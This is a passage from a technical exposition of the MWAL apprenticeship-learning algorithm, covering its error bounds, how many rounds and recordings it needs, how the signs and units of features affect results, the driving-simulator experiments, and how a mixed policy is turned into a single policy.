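This is four times the number for features between 0 and 1, because the range is twice as wide and enters the formula squared. It does not depend on the number of rounds, because MWAL measures the expert once and uses the same estimate in every round, so extra rounds create no new chances for error. It also does not depend on the number of possible weightings, which is infinite, because if every feature's estimate is within $\varepsilon'$ of its true value, so is every weighted average of the estimates.

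This error counts twice because the estimate enters the argument in two places. It affects the weights that MWAL chooses, and it also affects the comparison between the finished mixture and the expert. Let $e$ be the list of errors in the expert's estimated feature expectations. The exact loss is

$$\bar w\cdot e-w^*\cdot e$$

The loss approaches $2\varepsilon'$ only if the estimates of the expert from the recordings are too high on the features that MWAL weighted heavily and too low on those weighted heavily in the true reward. If the error is the same on every feature, the two terms cancel. But suppose the estimates on the original roads are 0.05 too high for speed and 0.05 too low for safety. The apprentice then takes road A with probability 7/12 and beats the expert by 0.15 on speed but only 0.05 on safety, so its guaranteed lead falls from 0.1 to 0.05.

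When recordings stop early, the missing tail of each trajectory adds an error of at most $\varepsilon_H$ to the estimate of each of the expert's features. This error also counts twice, and unlike sampling error, it does not shrink with more recordings.

**Inexact planning.** If each policy is within $\varepsilon_P$ of optimal for its weights, the guarantee against the expert weakens by at most $\varepsilon_P$. Only the average error over the rounds matters, so the planner can be less precise in some rounds if it is more precise in others.

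**Inexact feature expectations.** MWAL's update uses an estimate of each policy's feature expectations, with an error of up to $\varepsilon_F$ per feature. We convert from true to estimated payoffs before applying the regret bound and back again afterwards, so the error counts twice. As with the expert's estimate, an error that is the same on every feature cancels.

Random simulation errors can contribute much less than $2\varepsilon_F$, because they average out over many rounds. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) relies on this. In each round, its reward player uses the features of a single visited state and action instead of the policy's full feature expectations. The bound on total regret after $K$ rounds has one part that grows as $\sqrt{K}$ and another that grows as $K/\sqrt{\tau_E}$, where $\tau_E$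 measures the amount of expert data. After dividing by $K$, the first part vanishes as $K$ grows, but the second stays constant and only more expert data can reduce it.

**Rewards that are not quite linear.** Let $\varepsilon_R$ be the largest difference in any state between the true reward and the best weighted sum of the features. This difference changes a policy's value by at most $\varepsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$. It can lower the apprentice's value and raise the expert's, so the total error is at most $2\varepsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$. When $\gamma=0.9$ the coefficient of $\varepsilon_R$ is 20, by far the largest of all the coefficients. Neither more rounds nor more recordings can reduce this error, because it comes from the list of features.

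### How many rounds and recordings

With $\gamma=0.9$, each feature's discounted total runs from −10 to 10. For ten features, $\varepsilon'=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the recording formula then gives $200\ln 400$, which rounds up to 1,199 trajectories. The number of rounds depends heavily on which version of the regret argument we use.

| Basis for the number of rounds | Rounds |
|---|---|
| Published formula | 1,037 |
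| Corrected formula, $72\ln k/a^2$ | 16,579 |
| Solving $4\Delta_T=a$ exactly | 7,552 |
| Larger step, $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln k/T}$, with Hoeffding's bound | 1,843 |

More than half of the corrected number of rounds is there only to keep the formula simple. The last row uses about twice MWAL's step size, so it changes the algorithm as well as the proof. With that larger step size, including the 4 requires less than twice the published number of rounds.

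A designer who has already run 1,037 rounds with MWAL's own step size still has a guarantee, but a weaker one. The loss due to regret can be up to about 2.8 instead of 1. Adding the allowance of 2 for the recordings gives a tolerance of about 4.8 instead of 3.

The other errors add to this. The next table uses the corrected number of rounds and modest values for the remaining errors.

| Source of error | Assumed size | Coefficient | Loss in value |
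|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance in the recordings | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Recordings that stop early | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Planning | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Feature expectations | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Non-linear reward, per step | 0.01 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Total | | | 3.7 |

A loss of 3.7 is 0.37 per step, on features that range from −1 to 1. That is a large tolerance given nearly 1,200 demonstrations of 47 steps each. Halving $\varepsilon'$ would require four times as many demonstrations and rounds.

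The theorem gives regret and chance error the same $\varepsilon'$, but a designer can divide the tolerance differently to trade more rounds, which take computing time, for fewer recordings, which take the expert's time. With 100 states and four actions, 16,579 rounds of value iteration take about 44 billion multiplications, a small job for a modern computer. If regret is limited to 0.2 and chance error to 1.4, the total for these two sources is still 3. The designer then needs 612 recordings instead of 1,199, and the corrected formula gives about 414,000 rounds.

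Syed and Schapire also state the theorem for the case with no expert, where $\mu_E=0$. They still divide the tolerance into three parts, although two of those parts are for error from the recordings, and here there are none. The whole tolerance is therefore available for regret. This covers the missing 4 whenever $\varepsilon'(1-\gamma)\le 3/8$, so the published number of rounds is sufficient in that case.

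### Why the bound is so loose on the roads

After 100 rounds on the original three roads, the regret bound is 0.5 per step, which guarantees only that the apprentice is at most 0.4 behind the expert. The mixture actually beats the expert by 0.1 on both features.

We can see where the 0.5 comes from by repeating the proof with the numbers from the run. Let $w$ again put all its weight on safety.

| Part of the bound | Size per step |
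|---|---|
| Treating the final relative entropy as zero | 0.263 |
| Using a line for $\beta^x$ and $-z$ for $\ln(1-z)$ | 0.118 |
| Treating the average loss of $w$ as 1 | 0.108 |
| Simplifying the formula for $\beta$ | 0.009 |
| Actual regret | 0.001 |
| Total | 0.499 |

More than half comes from the first row. The proof covers the case where the weights start equal and finish entirely on one feature. On the roads they finish where they started, so the relative entropy is still $\ln 2$ at the end, and the proof drops all of it from the inequality. The third row arises because the average rescaled loss is 0.525, not 1.

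The wide range makes the values in every row larger. On the roads, the per-step gap $g$ runs only from −0.2 to 0.4. A designer who knew this could use $x=(g+0.2)/0.6$ and multiply the regret by 0.6 instead of 4. The same proof would then guarantee parity after 58 rounds instead of about 2,270.

If the designer keeps the standard range, a better proof can improve the guarantee only to a limited extent. The worst-case regret that Gravin and colleagues prove exact for large $T$ would lower the 0.5 to about 0.24. Some games with two features are also much harder for MWAL than the roads. Suppose one policy is ahead of the expert by 2 on the first feature and behind by 0.5 on the second, and the only alternative is to copy the expert. The game value is 0. In a run of 100 rounds, the planner takes the first policy 20 times before it switches to copying, which leaves the mixture 0.1 behind the expert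 on the second feature. Any guarantee that depends only on the number of features and rounds must also hold for this game, so after 100 rounds it could not ensure more than a tie with the expert on the roads.

A designer can get a much better guarantee by measuring the result. The mixture's smallest gap is a lower bound on the game value $v^*$, because no mixture can have a smallest gap above $v^*$. The planner's payoff in any round is an upper bound, because a best response always earns at least $v^*$. On the roads, the planner earns 0.1 in the first round, and the mixture's smallest gap after two rounds is also 0.1. The two bounds are equal, which proves that the mixture is optimal without using the regret bound.

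Because the designer is checking a finished mixture, errors in the expert's estimate and in the policies' feature expectations count only once in the comparison with the expert. Suppose the smallest measured gap is 2 in value units and the errors are the same size as in the table above. Subtracting 1 for chance, 0.1 for recordings that stop early, 0.1 for the feature expectations and 0.2 for the non-linear reward leaves 0.6. The apprentice then beats the expert by at least that much with probability at least 95%, however few rounds it took to find the mixture.

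## What the signs and units of the features decide

MWAL can produce an apprentice with higher values than the expert on every feature, but this is an improvement only if more of each feature is better. The algorithm assumes this by using only non-negative weights, so a state with at least as much of every feature as another has at least as high a reward under any allowed weights. Syed therefore tells designers to negate any feature that counts something bad, such as crashes, before running the algorithm.

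The apprentice can do better than the expert under all the weightings at once because the signs are known. Abbeel and Ng allowed negative weights, so no departure from the expert was guaranteed to be an improvement, and matching the expert was the safest choice.

### The cost of a wrong sign

On the original three roads, the even mixture of A and B averages 0.6 on safety and the expert averages 0.5. Suppose the designer has the sign of the safety feature wrong, and the true weights are 0 for speed and −1 for safety. The mixture then does 0.1 worse per step than the expert. If the true weights are $p$ for speed and $-(1-p)$ for safety, the mixture's advantage is $0.1(2p-1)$, so the mixture does worse than the expert whenever safety matters more than speed.

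More rounds and more recordings do not help, and the problem does not show up in the results, because the smallest measured gap is computed from the same features and is still +0.1. Syed and Schapire's theorem formally covers this case, since the mismatch can be treated as a reward that is not quite linear. But when the true reward is minus safety, the resulting allowance is 2.4 per step, while safety differs by only 0.6 between the roads.

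Some features are good only up to a point. Drivers may want more speed below the limit and less above it, so neither a positive nor a negative sign is right for speed as a whole. The designer can replace speed with two features for which a higher value is never worse. The first rises with speed up to the limit and then stays constant, and the second is zero up to the limit and falls beyond it.

### Adding the negative of a feature

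If the designer does not know a feature's sign, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. Weight on the negative has the same effect as a negative weight on the original. Including both protects the apprentice against a wrong sign, but it forces every optimal mixture to match the expert on that feature.

Let $g$ be an optimal mixture's gap on feature $\phi_i$. Its gap on $-\phi_i$ is $-g$. The smaller of the two is $-|g|$, so the mixture's smallest gap over all features is at most $-|g|$. That smallest gap equals the game value, which is never negative, so $g$ must be zero.

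By the same argument, no mixture can have a smallest gap above zero when both $\phi_i$ and $-\phi_i$ are features, so $v^*=0$ however many other features have known signs. Syed and Schapire note that $v^*$ is zero when every feature's negative is also a feature, but one such pair is enough. MWAL's mixture is only approximately optimal. If its smallest gap is within $\tau$ of $v^*$, its gap on $\phi_i$ lies between $-\tau$ and $\tau$.

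The apprentice can still gain on the remaining features when the game value is zero. On the roads with speed, safety and negated safety, a mixture ties with the expert on safety if it takes road A twice as often as road B. Copying the expert satisfies this condition, as does taking A two thirds of the time and B one third, which gains 0.2 on speed. Both are optimal in the worst case, and the guarantee allows either. As the number of rounds grows, MWAL approaches the mixture of A and B, because one of those roads always beats the expert's road while speed has any weight.

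A designer who can limit how negative the weight might be can give up less of the game value. Suppose the weight on safety could be negative, but at worst −0.3 when speed has weight 0.7. Adding the feature $0.7\times\text{speed}-0.3\times\text{safety}$ covers this case and every mixture of it with the original weightings. The optimal apprentice then takes road A 55% of the time and gains 0.13 on speed and 0.07 on safety. The game value falls from 0.1 to 0.07, whereas adding the full negative of safety would reduce it to zero.

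The number of rounds grows with $\ln k$, so going from ten features to twenty by adding their negations requires about 30% more rounds. It requires no more recordings, because the estimate for a negated feature is wrong exactly when the estimate for the original is.

### When the apprentice can only imitate

In the extreme case Syed describes, each state has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, and the designer also includes the negative of every feature. An environment with 100 states then has 200 features. The allowed weights can express any reward function on the states, up to a constant factor, so the designer has told the apprentice essentially nothing about the reward.

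The feature expectation for each of these indicators is the expected discounted number of visits to its state. To match all of them, the apprentice has to visit every state as often as the expert does. If the expert spends a fifth of the time touching other cars, the apprentice must do the same.

The constant factor also weakens the guarantee. If the true reward is 1 in half of the 100 states and −1 in the other half, the absolute values of its weights add up to 100, while the allowed weights add up to 1. A shortfall of 0.01 under the allowed weights can therefore be a shortfall of 1 in the true reward.

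At the other extreme, there is only one feature, its sign is known, and it serves as the reward. The weight player then has only one choice, so the planner finds an optimal policy in the first round and the expert's recordings don't affect it. Between these extremes, each feature whose sign the designer is sure of gives the apprentice some room to improve on the expert.

### Changing the units

The designer also has to choose a scale for each feature. Syed asks whether measuring speed in kilometres per hour instead of miles per hour would make the apprentice drive faster, since all the readings would be higher.

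We can answer this on the three roads. Halve the safety feature and leave speed alone. Road A's gaps become +0.4 and −0.1, and road B's become −0.2 and +0.2. If the apprentice takes A with probability $a$ and B otherwise, the optimal mixture makes the two gaps equal:

$$0.6a-0.2=0.2-0.3a$$

The solution is now $a=4/9$ instead of 1/2. In the original units, the apprentice's lead is 0.067 on speed and 0.133 on safety, compared with 0.1 on each before. Rescaling shrinks the measured lead on safety, so the apprentice needs a larger lead there in the original units.

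| Scale of safety relative to speed | Share of road A | Gain on speed | Gain on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.364 | 0.018 | 0.182 |
| 1/2 | 0.444 | 0.067 | 0.133 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.556 | 0.133 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 0.636 | 0.182 | 0.018 |

The gains are in the original units. Measuring speed in kilometres per hour instead of miles per hour multiplies the speed readings by about 1.6 relative to safety. This lowers road A's share to 46%, so the apprentice drives more slowly on average.

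The share of A stays between one third and two thirds at any scale, because multiplying a gap by a positive number can't change its sign. In that range, the apprentice does at least as well as the expert on both features. When the apprentice can match the expert, the units affect only how it divides its gains.

When the apprentice cannot match the expert, the units also determine how it divides its losses among the features. In the earlier example with an almost unreachable star, the optimal apprentice circled the star on every trip and did worse on speed and safety as a result. If the star feature is halved, it circles the star on only 73% of trips.

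Syed proves that some changes of scale are harmless if the apprentice uses the lexicographic rule, which raises the smallest gap first and then the next smallest. Suppose one mixture gains 0.1 on each of three features, while another gains 0.1 on the first two and 0.2 on the third. Both are optimal in the worst case. If the designer doubles the first two features, only the second mixture remains optimal, but the lexicographic rule would have chosen it even before the doubling.

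The theorem requires that all the features tied for the smallest gap be scaled by the same factor and that the gaps on the other features stay larger. If some mixture did better than the lexicographic mixture in the new units, it would have a larger gap on every tied feature in the old units. Adding a tiny share of it to the lexicographic mixture would then raise the smallest gap above the game value, which is impossible. In the three-road example, speed and safety tie, so the theorem doesn't cover changing the scale of only one of them.

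In the game against the weights, enlarging a feature on which the apprentice is already ahead reduces its influence, but when a training method adds rewards together, enlarging one of them increases its influence. *MO-GRPO* (2025) examines Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method for language models that compares several answers to the same prompt. Given several rewards, GRPO tended to optimise those that varied a lot and not those that varied little. In a translation task, it improved readability but reduced consistency with the original text. Equalising the variances of the rewards corrected this.

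### The driving experiment

Syed and Schapire compared MWAL with Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm on the simulated three-lane highway, using the speed, collision and off-road features. One expert always drove at top speed and was indifferent to collisions. Another drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The researchers also ran MWAL without an expert.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road driving per second |
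|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection, from the fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL, from the fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection, from the bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL, from the bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection algorithm copied both experts. MWAL kept the fast expert's speed with fewer than half the collisions, and did better than the bad expert on all three features.

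The guarantee does not explain the first of these gains. The fast expert's speed feature is already at its maximum of 1 on every step, so no policy can have a positive gap on speed, and $v^*$ is zero. An exact copy of the expert, with 1.1 collisions per second, would also have been optimal in the worst case. The lexicographic rule may explain the improvement.

Because the true reward might depend on speed alone, MWAL did not slow down to avoid the remaining collisions. The features' units also keep the effect of collisions small. If there are ten steps per second, as the off-road counts roughly suggest, and each collision lasts one step, then half a collision per second means contact on one step in twenty. Slowing from fast to medium lowers the speed feature by 1/4 at every step. Avoiding contact raises the collision feature by 1/2 on one step in twenty, an average of 1/40 per step. Slowing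 down therefore increases the reward only if the collision feature has more than ten times the weight of speed.

For the bad expert, the guarantee does explain much of the gain. Under the same assumptions, this expert touches another car on about 22% of steps and averages 0.39 on the collision feature. The maximum is 0.5, so $v^*$ is at most about 0.11 per step. MWAL's policy beats the expert by that much on collisions and by more on the other two features, so $v^*$ is about 0.11, and only a policy that never collides can attain it. The guarantee doesn't require medium speed on every trip, however, since a lottery with slow, safe driving on about half of the trips would still be optimal.

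This evidence is limited. Syed and Schapire call the simulator a toy, and they report single figures with no measure of spread. They also chose features whose signs were plainly right and an expert that Syed describes as close to the worst possible driver.

### Planning without an expert

If there are no demonstrations, Syed and Schapire set the expert's feature expectations to zero and leave the rest of MWAL unchanged. The apprentice then maximises its own value under the worst weights:

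$$v_0=\max_{\psi}\,\min_{w}\,w\cdot\mu(\psi)=\max_{\psi}\,\min_i\,\mu_i(\psi)$$

With exact planning and a reward that is exactly linear, the regret argument from before gives

$$V(\bar\psi)\ge v_0-\frac{4\Delta_T}{1-\gamma}$$

On the three roads, $v_0$ is 0.6 per step, or 6 in value units when $\gamma=0.9$. Unlike $v^*$, it can be negative, because the proof that $v^*\ge 0$ depends on comparing the apprentice with an expert it can match. For example, if every feature measures a cost, $v_0$ is minus the lowest worst-case cost.

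This version can also reach the same guarantee in a quarter as many rounds. Because there is no expert to subtract, the per-step payoffs lie between −1 and 1, half the previous range. The designer can therefore replace the usual rescaling with $x(i)=((1-\gamma)\mu_i(\pi_t)+1)/2$, which changes the 4 in the bound to a 2.

In the driving simulator, the apprentice without an expert drove at medium speed, with no collisions and no off-road driving. This policy maximizes the worst-case reward, as Syed and Schapire say, but so does driving slowly and safely, because the collision and off-road features never exceed 1/2 and the speed feature is already 1/2 at the slowest speed. The planner selects medium speed only because MWAL never reduces the weight on speed to zero.

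As on the roads, the result without an expert also depends on where each feature's zero is set. If the designer subtracts 1/2 from the speed feature, medium speed scores only 1/4. Suppose the apprentice can choose only between medium speed without contact and top speed with contact on one step in twenty. The worst-case policy, which is meant to be cautious, then drives at top speed on about 91% of trips and hits other cars.

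Some recent methods for training language models on several rewards use similar weights to favour whichever reward is lowest. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, trained small models to predict how different countries and demographic groups answer survey questions, with a separate reward for each group. They make each group's weight proportional to $e^{-10h}$, where $h$ is a running average of its past rewards, so a group whose average is 0.1 below another's gets about 2.7 times as much weight. The worst-served group's score was up to 28% higher than with simple averaging. MWAL's guarantee does not carry over, because the running average gradually discounts old rounds and the weights are used in a nonlinear formula instead of a weighted sum. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) includes a method built on GRPO that is closer to MWAL. It raises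 the logarithm of a reward's weight according to how far that reward falls below a reference value, which is used in place of the expert's average. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) also moves weight towards the tasks with the lowest rewards, but in its rule for the strict worst case, the change in the logarithm of a task's weight is proportional to the current weight. A task whose weight has become tiny therefore regains it much more slowly than a feature would in MWAL.

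## Which policy comes out

MWAL returns a random mixture of the policies from all its rounds, and the guarantee covers only the mixture. The planner chooses each policy $\pi_t$ to do well under that round's weights $w_t$, so a single policy may do badly under the true weights $w^*$. The regret bound applies to totals over all rounds, and dividing those totals by $T$ gives the mixture's feature gaps.

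At least one policy in the mixture is as good as the mixture under $w^*$, as Syed and Schapire point out, because an average cannot exceed its largest term. But the apprentice doesn't know $w^*$, so it can't identify that policy. On the original three roads, let $p$ be the true weight on speed. Road A beats the expert by $0.6p-0.2$ and road B by $0.4-0.6p$, while the even mixture beats the expert by 0.1 whatever $p$ is. Keeping only road A does worse than the expert if $p$ is below one third, and keeping only road B does worse if $p$ is above two thirds. The expert's road would guarantee a tie, but MWAL never selects it, because A or B always beats it by at least 0.1 under the current weights.

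Syed mentions two more drawbacks of the lottery. The guarantee holds only on average over the draw, not on any single trip. And if the policies differ widely, it is hard to describe what the apprentice will do.

### One policy with the same value

A stationary policy chooses its action, or its action probabilities, from the current state alone. It is possible to turn any mixed policy into a single stationary policy of equal value. The conversion uses occupancy measures. The occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ is the expected discounted number of times it takes action $a$ in state $s$:

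$$x^{\pi}(s,a)=E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}(s_t=s,\ a_t=a)\right]$$

Add up the occupancy measures of all the policies in MWAL's mixture, then divide by the total for each state:

$$\hat\pi(s,a)=\frac{\sum_t x^{\pi_t}(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\sum_t x^{\pi_t}(s,a')}$$

If the mixture never visits a state, the denominator is zero and any action will do there.

The proof relies on a set of balance equations. The visits to a state must equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from other states:

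$$\sum_a x(s,a)=D(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a}x(s',a)\,\theta(s',a,s)$$

Every occupancy measure satisfies these equations, and because they are linear, so does the average of several occupancy measures. Syed and colleagues prove the converse: any non-negative solution $x$ is the occupancy measure of the policy we get by dividing each entry of $x$ by the total for its state. This holds because the equations have only one solution for the visit counts once the action probabilities are fixed and $\gamma$ is below 1. The new policy therefore takes each action in each state as often as the mixture does, so it has the same feature expectations and the same value under every weighting.

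Averaging the action probabilities directly gives the wrong answer when some policies visit a state more often than others. Suppose a car starts on a motorway with the same speed and safety as road A. One policy stays on it forever. The other takes the first exit, onto country roads like road B, and never returns. With $\gamma=0.9$ and the original expert, the results are as follows.

| Policy | Motorway visits | Country visits | Speed gap | Safety gap |
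|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 0 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Leave at once | 1 | 9 | −0.14 | +0.34 |
| Even lottery | 5.5 | 4.5 | +0.13 | +0.07 |
| Converted policy | 5.5 | 4.5 | +0.13 | +0.07 |
| Averaged action probabilities | 1.8 | 8.2 | −0.09 | +0.29 |

Averaging the probabilities makes the car leave the motorway with probability 1/2 at every step, so it soon leaves and does worse than the expert on speed. The correct calculation gives the staying policy ten times as much influence on the motorway, because it spends ten times as long there, so the converted policy stays with probability 10/11 at each step.

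The two policies have equal expected totals, but their individual trips differ. Half the trips under the lottery stay on the motorway forever, while every trip under the converted policy eventually leaves, after 11 steps on average. The equality depends on the discount factor. If we keep the probability of 10/11 but count visits with $\gamma=0.99$, the converted policy spends 10% of its discounted time on the motorway and the lottery spends 50.5%.

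The conversion requires the occupancy measure of every policy in the mixture, which normally means knowing the transition function. It does not require the true weights or the expert's recordings. Syed and colleagues compute the occupancy measures by solving a linear program in each round. On a 64-by-64 grid, this version took about an hour to reach 95% of the expert's value, whereas MWAL with value iteration took less than two minutes.

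Most of that extra time is avoidable. A program that computes feature expectations from state visits already has the visit counts for each state-action pair, because a deterministic policy takes the same action on every visit to a state. It can add these counts to a running total and discard the old policies. If the transition function is unknown, Syed suggests a form of Q-learning by Wang and colleagues that learns occupancy measures from experience. In an environment with too many states to list, the lottery may still be more practical, since it requires only the stored policies.

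### Which of the optimal mixtures?

Many games have several mixtures that attain the game value, and some of these are better than others on the remaining features. The lexicographic rule selects among them by maximizing the smallest gap first and then the next smallest. A mixture selected this way is called a lexicographic optimum.

Syed proves that such an optimum always exists and that all lexicographic optima have the same gap on each feature. For example, mixtures with gaps of (0.1, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1) rank equally under this rule, but neither can be a lexicographic optimum because an equal mix of the two has gaps of (0.2, 0.2), which ranks higher.

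MWAL should approach this optimum because it gives more weight to features with smaller average gaps so far. When the planner can't improve the worst feature any further, the choice among the remaining policies depends on the next-worst feature.

This reasoning can fail, as Syed shows with a family of games that have three features and four policies. The rescaled gaps are

$$\begin{pmatrix}a+\varepsilon & a-\varepsilon & a+2\varepsilon & a-2\varepsilon\\ a-\varepsilon & a+\varepsilon & a-2\varepsilon & a+2\varepsilon\\ 2a & 2a & a & a\end{pmatrix}$$

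where $0<a\le 1/2$ and $0<\varepsilon<a/4$. Setting $a=1/2$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$ and undoing the rescaling gives these gaps per step:

| Feature | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Second | −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Third | +2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |

The game value is 0. An even mixture of policies 1 and 2 attains it, with gaps of 0, 0 and 2. An even mixture of policies 3 and 4 also attains it, with gaps of 0, 0 and 0. The first mixture is better because its third gap is larger and the other two are the same, and it is the lexicographic optimum.

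MWAL first alternates between policies 1 and 2, then switches permanently to alternating between policies 3 and 4. When the first feature has more weight than the second, the planner chooses policy 3 over policy 1 if $w(1)-w(2)>10\,w(3)$. During the first phase, the third feature's weight shrinks exponentially relative to the others. The difference between the first two weights keeps returning to about the same size, because policies 1 and 2 shift it in opposite directions. Eventually the third weight is small enough that the inequality holds, and the planner makes the switch.

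With $T=10{,}000$ and MWAL's step size, the planner uses policies 1 and 2 for the first 1,201 rounds and policies 3 and 4 for the rest. The mixture's gap on the third feature is only 0.24, though it could have been 2. Longer runs do worse, with a gap of 0.03 after a million rounds. MWAL's guarantee holds in both cases, since it requires only that the mixture do nearly as well as the expert. Syed proves that this failure occurs for every fixed $\beta$ and all positive starting weights.

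Syed's remedy, MW(λ), keeps every weight above a minimum. The planner uses $(1-\lambda)w_t(i)+\lambda/k$ in place of $w_t(i)$, while the update stays the same. In the example, $\lambda=0.01$ keeps the third weight above 0.003. The planner would then switch policies only if the first two weights differed by more than 0.03, but the difference never reaches 0.001, so it uses policies 1 and 2 for the whole run. In general, a larger $\lambda$ protects the neglected features better but can lower the worst gap by up to $\lambda$ in rescaled units. Syed's proof that MW(λ) approaches the lexicographic optimum covers only this family of games.

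### Experts that are good at only one thing

Syed and colleagues compared MWAL with a linear programming algorithm that solves the same game and has the same guarantee. They used the driving simulator and three experts, each optimal for one feature and mediocre on the other two. They scored each policy under 10,000 random weightings and averaged the results.

| Expert | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road driving per second | Expert's score | Linear programming | MWAL |
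|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fast" | Fast | 1.1 | 10 | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| "Avoid" | Slow | 0 | 10 | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| "Road" | Slow | 1.1 | 0 | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

When all the weight was on the expert's best feature, both algorithms tied with the expert, which was already optimal for that feature. The game value is therefore zero in all three cases, so only a tie is guaranteed. Under the random weightings, both algorithms beat the expert, but linear programming achieved only 28% to 39% of MWAL's improvement.

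The scores are too high for weights that sum to one. With $\gamma=0.9$, the largest possible feature expectations are 10 for speed and 5 for each of the other two. Uniformly sampled weights that sum to one average 1/3 each, so the average score could not be much above $20/3\approx 6.67$. Syed and colleagues presumably did not normalise the sampled weights. If they drew each weight independently between 0 and 1, the maximum average score would be about 10, which fits the table. This would not change the ranking, because the score measures the sum of a policy's three feature expectations as long as the three weights have the same average.

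In the 2008 paper, Syed and colleagues describe the difference as linear programming failing to break ties well between policies that beat the expert. In his thesis, Syed speculates that MWAL does better because of its lexicographic properties. Nobody computed the lexicographic optimum for the simulator, although Miltersen and Sørensen's method can find it in smaller games by solving a sequence of linear programs.

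Results from the same simulator cast some doubt on this explanation. With the bad expert in the 2007 experiment, MWAL's policy had gaps of about 0.11 on collisions, 0.25 on speed and 0.4 on the off-road feature, assuming ten steps per second. But Syed's first hand-written reward had produced a policy that drove fast, hit nothing and stayed on the grass. Its gaps on the same features were about 0.11, 0.5 and −0.1. Using that policy on 20% of trips and MWAL's on the rest would leave the collision gap at 0.11 and raise the second smallest gap from 0.25 to about 0.30. If these rounded figures are right, MWAL's policy was not the lexicographic optimum.

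A simpler explanation also fits the table. MWAL never reduces a weight to zero, so an exact planner never returns a policy with a collision that it could avoid without worsening another feature. A linear program that maximises only the smallest gap can return such a policy if another feature determines that gap. This would give MWAL an advantage even when it doesn't reach the lexicographic optimum.

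### Using only the last policy

A designer could avoid both the lottery and the conversion by keeping only the policy from the last round. This fails on the original roads because the last policy is always A or B. But Syed proves that if the gaps in the lexicographic optimum are all different, then from some round on, each new best response is a lexicographic optimum and beats the expert by at least $v^*$.

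Suppose one feature has a strictly smaller gap than the others at the optimum. Its average gap stays below theirs, so its share of the weight approaches one exponentially fast. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so eventually no gain on the other features can make up for a loss on this one. The planner must then choose a policy with the largest possible gap on the worst feature. By the same argument, it chooses among those policies by the gap on the second worst feature, then the third, and so on.

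The theorem also requires $\beta\ge 1/(1+\delta/2)$, where $\delta$ is the smallest difference between two of the optimal gaps in rescaled units. With MWAL's formula for $\beta$, this condition becomes $T\ge 8\ln k/\delta^2$.

In this example, the planner chooses among road A, the expert's road, and road C. Road C has gaps of +0.16 on speed and +0.15 on safety. It has the best safety of the three, so it is the lexicographic optimum. The planner takes C in every round, but the theorem would apply only after about 890,000 rounds, because C's two gaps differ by only 0.01.

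The condition no longer holds when road B is added back. The best mixture takes B on one trip in 61 and C on the rest, which makes both gaps about 0.154. In runs of more than about 15,000 rounds with MWAL's step size, the planner occasionally takes B. The last policy is usually C, but it can be B, which is 0.2 behind the expert on speed.

Syed shows that the condition is quite restrictive. It can hold only if a single deterministic policy is optimal and the worst weighting is unique, with all its weight on one feature. It fails in any game where the apprentice has to balance two features. It also fails in any game that includes both a feature and its negative, since the optimal gap is zero on each, so a designer who includes both because they are unsure of a feature's sign cannot rely on this result.

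### Last-round convergence when both players learn

Most research on last-round convergence studies games in which both players adjust their strategies gradually. If both use ordinary multiplicative weights, their average strategies approach an optimal pair, but the strategies they play in each round move towards the boundary of the strategy space. Optimistic updates, which count the latest payoffs twice, can make the last-round strategies converge too, though sometimes very slowly.

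Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, explain the slow cases for games with a unique optimal pair of strategies that gives every move positive probability. If the smallest of these probabilities, $\delta$, is close to zero, the players spend many rounds near the edge of the set of strategies, where each update barely brings them closer to the optimum. The distance shrinks exponentially, but at a rate that depends on roughly $e^{-1/\delta}$, which is about 0.14 for $\delta=1/2$ and $2\times10^{-9}$ for $\delta=0.05$. A matching lower bound shows that a better proof could not remove this dependence.

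A different approach makes the last round equal to the average. In *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) have each player play the running average of the strategies that an ordinary learning algorithm proposes. Because payoffs are linear, each player can still work out the feedback the algorithm needs. With optimistic updates, the error after $T$ rounds is of order $(\ln d)/T$, where $d$ is the larger player's number of moves. In *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*, Zhang (2026) studies players who do not know the game and see only their own payoffs and the opponent's moves. The error in round $t$ is then of order $\sqrt{d/t}$, ignoring logarithms, which is a useless bound for a policy player with $10^{60}$ deterministic policies.

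The algorithms in these papers are meant to play well in every round, which matters when the players act on their strategies while they learn. MWAL's rounds are only calculations, so only the policy it returns at the end has to be good. Cai and colleagues note that a trivial solution in such a case is to output the average in the last round. For MWAL, the occupancy-measure conversion does this by returning the average as a single stationary policy.

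Results for games where only one player learns by multiplicative weights are closer to MWAL, but they can show convergence for the wrong player. In *Last Round Convergence and No-Instant Regret in Repeated Games with Asymmetric Information* (2020), one player uses multiplicative weights and the other follows a rule designed to make the first player's strategy converge. For MWAL, this would mean that the reward weights converge, not the policies. Knowing the exact worst-case weights would still not be enough for the apprentice to choose a policy, because on the original roads those weights are equal and A and B are both best responses to them.

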